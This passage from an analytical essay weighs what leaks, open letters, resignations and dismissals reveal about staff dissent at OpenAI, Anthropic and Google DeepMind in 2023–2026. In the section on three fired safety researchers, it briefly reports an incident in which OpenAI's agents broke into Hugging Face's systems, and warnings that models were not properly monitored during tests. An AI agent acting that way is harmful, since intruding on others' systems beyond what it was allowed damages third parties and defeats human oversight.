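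Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, stated the claims on which the critics' case depends. As he understood it, the super PAC wouldn't exist in its current form without Lehane, and Lehane could shut it down. He asked people to correct him if he was wrong, and Lovely notes that nobody did. Silence on social media is little evidence that he was right, but Page had identified the weak point of any personal-capacity disclaimer. Even if an executive leaves an outside group alone, its managers may try to anticipate what the executive wants.

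### How far employees moved Brockman

According to Lovely's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message partly supports these accounts, since he apologized for the distraction to "people here". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He seems to have hoped to change the group's course as well as stop funding it.

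Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It hadn't come by the end of March, so the payment was already late before staff met Lehane in May or Kwon showed anyone the post. The February complaints could explain the delay, and so could Brockman's own doubts about the group. He told the Wall Street Journal in May that he didn't agree with all of its spending decisions.

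Some of the pressure that reporters described in October came too late to have affected Brockman's change of mind, which he announced on June 11. Seven employees' donations to the Guardrails Alliance became public only in July (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*), and around 100 Democratic campaign staffers published their letter against Leading the Future in September. These events may have made it harder for Brockman to change his mind again.

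Staff pressure almost certainly explains why he wrote to the staff. It probably also contributed to his decision about the money, but outsiders can't tell how much without seeing what he told the super PAC in the spring. His statement that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" doesn't rule out donating later.

### The Illinois reversal

Employees had also complained about legislation. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers of frontier AI from liability for catastrophes. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a developer whose model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, would have been liable only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, which the state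 would have had no means of enforcing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter bills elsewhere, called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Within about six weeks, OpenAI had switched to supporting a much stronger bill, SB 315. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill before the Illinois legislature passed it in May. The governor signed it on July 6. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the law requires leading AI companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay for yearly independent audits of whether they follow them. According to Transformer, OpenAI switched in the weeks after employees told the company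 they were disappointed by its support for the liability shield.

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was "a lot of debate" inside the company, but said that what it was seeing in its own technology and the speed of its progress "ultimately drives our policy positions". This is a poor explanation of a reversal that took six weeks, because OpenAI's models cannot have changed enough between April and May to turn the case for a liability shield into a case for compulsory audits. It may well explain the company's policy over two years.

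OpenAI had other reasons to drop SB 3444. Anthropic had publicly criticized it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. A lobbyist who didn't care what the staff thought could have advised OpenAI to abandon a losing and embarrassing position. Curi's sources close to the companies say executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and preferred to shape it.

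The behaviour of the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliate, Build American AI, complicates both explanations. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 once the bill had passed, shortly after OpenAI did. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, after spending millions against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it. OpenAI's researchers do not work for either group. If outside politics moved all three organizations, employees deserve less credit for OpenAI's endorsement. If the two groups were following OpenAI's lead, its employees may have been very influential, but the company also had more influence over the super PAC than the June post suggests.

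Employees' claims about their influence and the company's denials are both self-interested. Saying that pressure works can encourage colleagues to keep pressing, and saying that staff don't dictate policy can help executives win legislators' trust. One person close to the administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a policy leader, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The Illinois record does establish that some OpenAI staff opposed the company's official position on liability in April 2026, and that nothing the company published at the time revealed their opposition.

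### November 2023 in later documents

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the public had little information beyond a short announcement, many anonymous briefings and a letter from the staff. Reporting, an official review and evidence from a lawsuit have since supplied much of the missing detail.

One early dispute was over a director's freedom to publish. In October 2023, Helen Toner, an OpenAI director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals, with two co-authors. The paper gave Anthropic as an example because the company had held back its chatbot Claude to avoid adding to the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged. Altman complained that criticism from an OpenAI director carried a lot of weight, and Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that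 he lied to other directors to push her off the board. In March 2024, Altman conceded that he should have handled the matter with more grace and care.

The question of whether OpenAI's leaders can act in a personal capacity came up again in 2026. Altman had thought that a few paragraphs in a director's academic paper reflected on OpenAI. Three years later, the company asked everyone to treat a $25 million donation from Brockman, its president, as a personal matter. Either position is defensible, but OpenAI would have trouble defending both, and Brockman admitted on Slack that his donation did reflect on the company.

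In announcing Altman's dismissal, the board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Many people concluded that the directors had acted out of fear of the technology. In March 2024, however, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

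Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave the fullest account under oath. Lawyers questioned him in October 2025 for a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. For at least a year, while outsiders would have counted him among Altman's supporters, he had been thinking about Altman's removal and waiting until the board's membership made it possible.

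Sutskever's testimony is strong evidence of what he believed but much weaker evidence of what Altman did. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on her for some of the claims without checking them with the people involved, and said he had mistaken second-hand knowledge for knowledge.

He also testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer at Altman's dismissal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either. He misjudged their reaction even though he sat on the board and had worked with them for years, which is a reason for caution when outsiders infer the staff's opinions from a few public posts.

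### What a 95% signature rate can show

By the evening of November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman says that about 95% of the staff signed and that the rush to sign temporarily crashed the shared document. He took this as an overwhelming show of support.

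Employees were under a lot of pressure to sign the letter. It listed signatories by name, so anyone could check whether a colleague or manager had signed. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and many would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed. If the letter succeeded, those who hadn't signed would be working for Altman again, and everyone would know they hadn't asked for him back. If it failed, they would be left at a company without most of its staff.

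The signers also risked little by threatening to resign. Microsoft's chief executive had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, according to Fortune (2023), and another Fortune (2023) article that week reported that the signers threatened to follow Altman to a new research team at Microsoft. The threat would have been stronger evidence of conviction from someone with nowhere else to go. It gave the board a good deal of information about what would happen next, but gave outsiders much less about how strongly any one signer felt.

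The table shows how much pressure it would take to make the letter misleading. It assumes that everyone who wanted the letter's demands met signed it, and that some share of the other employees signed against their own preference. It then gives the real level of support that would produce a 95% signature rate.

| Share of unwilling employees who sign anyway | Share of staff who really support the letter |
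|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |

Even if half of the employees who didn't want to sign the letter signed anyway, nine in ten of the whole staff supported it. For real support to be as low as half, nine in ten of the unwilling employees would have had to sign. That is conceivable when the list of names is public and everyone's savings are at stake, but it is a strong assumption. Most of the staff probably did want the board to reverse its decision.

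The letter combined a complaint about the directors with a demand for Altman's return, and people could sign it sincerely for different reasons, such as thinking the board had bungled the dismissal or wanting the company to survive. Two of the signers, Murati and Sutskever, are known to have had grave doubts about Altman. Fortune (2025) relays Karen Hao's reporting in The Atlantic that Murati had told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence, and that Sutskever didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* lists Sutskever among the signers on the morning of November 20, three days after he had voted to dismiss Altman. He publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and promised to do all he could to reunite the company.

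The employees also signed without seeing the evidence. They complained in the letter that the directors had never given them any written support for the accusations. Sutskever had sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors, and we can't know how many employees would have signed if it had circulated with the letter. Their near-unanimity shows what they wanted that week, given what they knew, but not that 95% of them trusted Altman. The fact that both he and his critics could endorse OpenAI's mission is even weaker evidence of trust in him.

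### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given them money, so his lawyers looked for evidence about the founders' sincerity in 2017 rather than divisions among the staff. They found some in Brockman's private notes. In autumn 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had assured Musk that they wanted OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. That November, Brockman wrote in his notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were turning it into a company with shareholders three months later, "it was a lie". The judge cited the notes in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to a jury.

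Brockman's private notes come closer than anything else in this record to what Kuran called a private truth, since he had no audience to please. But people also use notes to try out thoughts they later reject. OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts and accused Musk's side of omitting the context, a negotiation in which Musk himself had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI. In the longer extracts, Brockman argues with himself over several weeks, so a single authentic line can misrepresent what he eventually concluded.

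### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's memos

The most revealing policy leak from Anthropic is a draft federal AI bill that the company had shared with Congress and that became public in October 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who listed Anthropic's inconsistencies that month, objected that the draft seemed meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems and that it would make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so too. He acknowledged that it also contained good provisions.

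A company looks two-faced if it praises state laws in public and privately drafts a bill to displace them. Many people had expected something else from Anthropic because of its public record. The company had supported California's SB 53 and, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had also opposed OpenAI's liability shield in Illinois and endorsed the audit bill.

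The contradiction is smaller than it looks, however. In a June 2025 New York Times article, Amodei had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws but had written that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede them. Anthropic had therefore already accepted that federal rules might replace state rules. But the public could not have predicted from his article how much state law the company would trade away, or how weak a federal power it would accept in return. Companies usually settle such details in private, and a draft may contain concessions that its writers expected to bargain over.

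Amodei admitted to Calvin that Anthropic could have better handled both the draft and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which was made after AI companies reached an agreement with the White House. But in the same reply he defended a more careful version of the idea, writing that Anthropic's efforts to raise the industry's standards are "hugely more effective" if it is at the frontier. The blunt remark reflected the company's strategy fairly accurately, and he seems to have regretted mainly how it sounded.

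None of this shows a division inside Anthropic. The policy staff may have written the draft with the full support of the researchers, or the researchers may have learned of it from the news. To tell which, an outsider would need a record like the one for OpenAI's June post, which includes employees' replies as well as the final text.

Amodei's leaked memos to his staff also show only the leader's side. In July 2025, WIRED published one in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought a business could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He had publicly warned about authoritarian governments gaining power from AI, and he expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy. Leaders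 don't usually rebut an objection at such length unless they think some of their readers hold it, so the memo is mild evidence that some employees were uneasy.

Amodei sent his staff a harsher memo in early 2026. The US government had just cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that OpenAI was misleading the public about that agreement, and suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because he had not flattered the president. The Information published the memo in March. The next day, Amodei apologized for its tone and said that he had written it within hours of the announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

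Amodei wrote both the angry memo and the apology for particular audiences, so the memo isn't necessarily the more honest of the two. The memo was for employees who admired the company for standing firm and could easily find work elsewhere. He wrote the apology while trying to reach a settlement with the government. Curi reports that researchers complicated those efforts, so Amodei had reason to worry about employees and the government at the same time. The apology dealt with the memo's tone and timing, and readers can't tell which of the memo's claims he would still defend.

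### Who chooses the record

The people who leak messages decide which ones outsiders see. An employee who is angry about a super PAC has a reason to leak a thread in which colleagues agree with her, but no reason to leak the many threads in which nobody mentions it. Reporters then select further, because employees forcing a president to back down is more newsworthy than employees who don't care. Leaked messages can therefore prove that a disagreement existed, but they can't show how common it was.

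The 24 "agree" reactions show that the critic had at least 24 sympathizers, assuming all of them meant it, but they set no upper limit on how many employees agreed. They equal about 0.5% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees, but would be 6% of the message's readers if only 400 people read it, and 40% if 60 did. Slack also shows who reacted, so an employee who agreed but had a cautious manager might not have clicked. Employees who disagreed may also have scrolled past without responding.

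Court records are biased in a different way, because each side picks the exhibits that help it and asks witnesses only the questions that bear on its claims. That is why Musk's case produced so much about the founders' promises and so little about what ordinary employees thought of those promises. But a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, which is not true of someone writing in Slack. And if one side quotes only part of a document, the other can produce the rest, as OpenAI did with Brockman's notes, whereas nobody has a comparable right to demand the rest of a leaked Slack channel.

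Leaks can also make people more guarded, as publication may have done at the Federal Reserve. The three safety researchers who warned of a chilling effect at OpenAI lost their jobs on October 1, 2026, the day before Lovely's story appeared, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to The Information. The critic whose message drew 24 reactions in June might not post it today, so a quieter Slack channel would not mean that she had changed her mind.

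## Resignations and dismissals

People who resign in protest usually sign their objections, so outsiders can ask what they knew and what they stood to gain. That is seldom possible with a leaked message. But people who resign are no longer members of the organization, and the colleagues who stayed may see things differently.

### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) recounts Leike's criticism and his move to Anthropic.

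Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, thought OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence and not ready for the consequences. He told Fortune (2024) that colleagues who tried to publish on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept the shares only because OpenAI later abandoned its threat to take them away.

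### Values, contracts and culture

Some of the people who left in 2026 objected to one decision, while others had less specific objections. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February and planned to explore a degree in poetry. MediaPost's *Anthropic, xAI Execs Disconnect From AI Ethical Concerns To Face Reality* summarizes his public note, in which he wrote that the world was in "peril" from several crises, including AI, and suggested that pressure at work often led employees to compromise their values.

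His complaint conflicts with Anthropic's picture of itself as a company that puts its values first, but MediaPost doesn't report any particular decision he objected to. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same month, which is weak evidence that he had the pledge in mind.

An OpenAI researcher who resigned that month was much more specific. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, she had "deep reservations" about the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT because she thought it could lead to manipulation of users. An employee can hold that view and think the risk of human extinction is negligible, so calling both her departure and Sharma's "safety resignations" would misdescribe at least one of them.

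Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought AI had a proper role in national security, but wrote that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight or lethal weapons acting without human authorization. OpenAI answered that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski could have accepted those limits and still resigned, because she objected to how quickly the company had made the decision. She also wrote that she respected Altman and the team.

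A research scientist at Google DeepMind left over a similar contract after campaigning for several months. By his own account, he began by urging Google to stop selling services to US immigration agencies, then tried to stop it from giving the Pentagon its AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. More than 125 colleagues added a heart to one of his messages on an internal channel. He sent a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign an unrestricted deal. Google then signed a deal with limits he considered weaker than those in OpenAI's.

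He describes private conversations only briefly and warns readers that they can't check his descriptions. The hearts suggest that many colleagues shared his opinion, yet nearly all the senior people he asked for help declined to act. He had concluded at the outset that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit but might listen if about ten hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. If he was right, an employee who agreed with him but was easy to replace had little reason to resign, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many people opposed the deal.

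David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October bears most directly on official statements, because he says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, summarizes his essay in The Atlantic. OpenAI says it uses iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

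OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was strengthening the security of its testing and its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He answered a complaint about culture with a list of measures. Both men could be right, since a company can add safeguards quickly and still rely on finding its mistakes after making them.

Nobody could have inferred Robinson's opinion of OpenAI's culture from the launch reports. He hasn't accused the company of publishing false reports, and someone who thinks an organization is unsafe can still write an accurate report on its model. He said he hadn't pushed harder from inside because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Overwork can therefore keep dissenters quiet even where nobody fears punishment.

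### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused the two companies of different failings. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call either company's safety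 work fake. He thought it inadequate under competitive pressure. He also said that Anthropic had not yet cut corners, so his case is mainly a prediction about where the race will lead.

Coxon also wrote that executives phrase things for the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". If he is right, their public statements understate their alarm, whereas the usual suspicion is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products.

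MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it acts to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The company's official comment on the resignation mentioned its strong safeguards. Its employees were much more forthcoming. In his post supporting Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

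Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, agreed in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is one team leader's impression of the companies he knows, and he may hear the private opinions of senior colleagues more often than those of recent recruits.

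Dario Amodei reportedly joined them. In a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes him as telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and his former colleagues largely agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon wrote that a remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a private company shouldn't launch the final stage of AI development. In an essay published the day before, Amodei favoured slower progress but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Hubinger thinks nobody at Anthropic yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and he works there on that problem. In the terms of List and Pettit's example, Coxon and his former colleagues share a premise about the danger but disagree about whether a careful company at the frontier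 makes the outcome better.

A survey of Anthropic's staff that covered only their estimates of the risk might therefore show near-unanimity and miss the division. High estimates don't predict who leaves, either. Hubinger put the risk above 10% and stayed at the company, and Carlsmith joined it with an estimate in double digits.

Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, the process Kuran described in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. The term fits Anthropic only loosely, because the company had discussed catastrophic scenarios in *Core views* in 2023 and Carlsmith had published his own estimate ten months before Coxon resigned. Coxon's posts exposed a far larger audience to opinions that attentive readers already knew some employees held. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News.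 The term would fit better if colleagues who had previously denied the danger began to admit it.

The lack of a senior rebuttal also does not prove that everyone agreed. An Anthropic manager who thought Coxon was alarmist would have had to say so to an anxious public, shortly before the company sold shares and while the chief executive was expressing sympathy. In this case, the pressure to stay silent fell on the optimists.

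Coxon was at Anthropic only briefly. According to paddo, he joined in July 2026 and left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though accounts of his exact tenure conflict. He therefore knew OpenAI better, and as a pretraining researcher he may have seen little of either company's safety work. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so their agreement matters more on that subject. Resigning gave Coxon a public role that few recent recruits have. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the City Council on October 5, alongside representatives of large AI companies.

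### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang helped lead the team that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

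OpenAI has defended the dismissals firmly but in general terms. Its statement said a "thorough investigation" found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

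On October 8, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to the press and said they had not knowingly exceeded their job mandates. Each also described the reason OpenAI had given them.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | That was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing |
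| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a message by accident within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI told him its reason orally, gave no details and put nothing in writing. The company's descriptions are hard to reconcile. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

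OpenAI and the researchers it fired do not openly disagree about policy. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. In a memo that OpenAI gave NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. But Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak and colleagues wrote that senior people had supported his contacts with other companies about keeping models monitorable. People who endorse the same recommendations can still disagree about how much an employee may tell outsiders to achieve them.

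Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 and asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood had worked with METR on the investigation. People who handle secrets often use disappearing messages as a precaution, but people can also use them to share secrets improperly. If the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can use them to prove what was said.

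The public record doesn't establish what information the three shared, with whom, or whether the rules clearly forbade it at the time. The members of Congress asked about all of this and requested answers by November 13. Even if a violation were proven, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI was punishing dissent without knowing how it treats employees who break the same rules but haven't dissented.

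Earlier cases left the same gap. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said managers had been unhappy that he warned the board about security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. According to KFGO, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

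The dismissals matter for the study of consensus whichever side is right, because remaining employees respond to what they think happened. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next, "without being told why". If the dismissals reduced each dissenter's chance of speaking publicly from 2% to 0.5%, a group of 300 dissenters would produce one or two public critics instead of six. Justified dismissals could have this effect too if the company doesn't explain them, and it may have good reasons not to, such as employees' privacy and possible lawsuits.

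The letter from Congress also records dissent by people who had not left. Citing the New York Times, the members wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

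### What leaving costs

A resignation is more convincing as a costly signal when the employee gives up more money by resigning. Suppose that one in 20 employees who think their company is reckless would resign and say so publicly, regardless of the cost. Among employees who don't think so, perhaps one in 200 would do the same, for fame or out of spite, if resigning cost a fortune, and perhaps one in 25 if it cost nothing. An observer who starts with even odds that an employee thinks the company is reckless should be about 91% confident of it after the expensive resignation, but only about 56% after the free one.

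Leaving or speaking out is stronger evidence of disagreement the more people expect to lose by it, after subtracting what they expect to gain. Kokotajlo made the clearest financial sacrifice, since he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. He later kept the shares, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because he expected to lose them when he refused. Coxon gave up unvested equity shortly before Anthropic's share offering and said he was leaving a highly paid industry. The value of his grant isn't public, and any OpenAI shares he had already earned would have made the loss easier to bear. Coxon and Robinson also gained attention. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone.

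Leike's move to Anthropic probably cost him much less, because AI companies compete for well-known researchers and often compensate them for shares they leave behind. He was still willing to work on frontier AI, so his complaint was about how OpenAI was doing it. Coxon backed up a wider objection by leaving both companies and the industry.

The three dismissed researchers didn't choose to leave, so their departure isn't evidence of their conviction. Only the risks they knowingly took beforehand could be, and they say they thought their conduct was permitted. Hubinger and Marks took a different kind of risk by criticizing the progress of the company that paid them. Amodei's sympathetic reply suggests that the risk at Anthropic was small, which reflects well on the company but makes their posts weaker evidence of conviction than the same words from an employee who expected punishment.

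### Who leaves, and which departures make the news

A list of departures is hard to interpret without knowing the ordinary rate of turnover, since people leave every large employer every year. Journalists often use such lists to argue that a company's safety staff are in revolt. In the invented company below, both groups have the same turnover, but reporters take far more interest in the safety researchers.

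| | Safety staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 2,000 |
| Departures in a year, at 15% | 15 | 300 |
| Share of departures that make the news | 40% | 1% |
| Departures in the news | 6 | 3 |

Two thirds of the departures reported in the news come from a group that makes up less than 5% of the staff, although its members are no more likely to leave than anyone else.

The count Kokotajlo gave Fortune in August 2024 is more persuasive. He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that departures that year had reduced the number to about 16. If a fifth of such a team left in a normal year, about four people would have gone in eight months, not 14. But the departures weren't independent. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May, after both its leaders left, and some researchers may have gone because they had lost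 their managers and projects. AI companies don't publish turnover by team, so nobody can compare this loss with those of other research groups.

Growth, rather than high turnover, mostly explains why Robinson could describe himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. Even if nobody who worked there in November 2023 had left, those employees would have made up only 17% of the workforce in March 2026.

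Many people leave for reasons unrelated to the company's official views. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines with Mira Murati, then returned in January 2026 with two colleagues. Treating his first departure as a sign of disagreement with OpenAI would mean treating his return as a sign of agreement. Employers can also give different accounts of how someone left. Fortune (2026) relays reports that Murati told her staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", while a memo by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said that Murati fired him after he told her he was thinking of leaving.

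A departing safety leader may also have several motives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics and the chief revenue officer among the people leaving OpenAI in August 2026, and attributes the recent changes mainly to business strategy. According to The Next Web, the head of safety left as the company merged safety into its research organization. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would involve safety staff in decisions about models from the start. Critics replied that safety staff would be less able to delay a launch. The head of safety may have left because he shared the critics' view, because the reorganization removed his job, or because he had a better offer.

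Farewell notes seldom reveal whether someone left over a disagreement, because people have reasons to be gracious to former colleagues who may one day hire them or invest in their companies. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence under Altman and its other leaders. Six months earlier, he had written the memo against Altman and voted to dismiss him. A month after the farewell, he announced a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He may have changed his mind about Altman between the vote and the note, but people who read only the note wouldn't have known he had ever opposed him. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, wrote with similar warmth about "the family we became" when he left in February 2026, and he may have been sincere.

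Companies can be equally uninformative about the people who leave. After Wu and several other founders left xAI, Elon Musk wrote that there were "very few regretted departures". This describes how the company felt about losing them, but it doesn't show whether they disagreed with the company, since an employer can have no regrets about losing someone precisely because that person disagreed.

Exit interviews would give a distorted picture of staff opinion even if everyone who left took part and answered honestly. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless, and 30% of them leave in a year, compared with 10% of the rest. Of the 140 people who leave, 60, or 43%, think the company is reckless, which is more than double the original 20%. Among the 860 who remain, the figure is 16%, so the chief executive could survey them and report that confidence in the company had risen.

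## Open letters by current staff and the companies' replies

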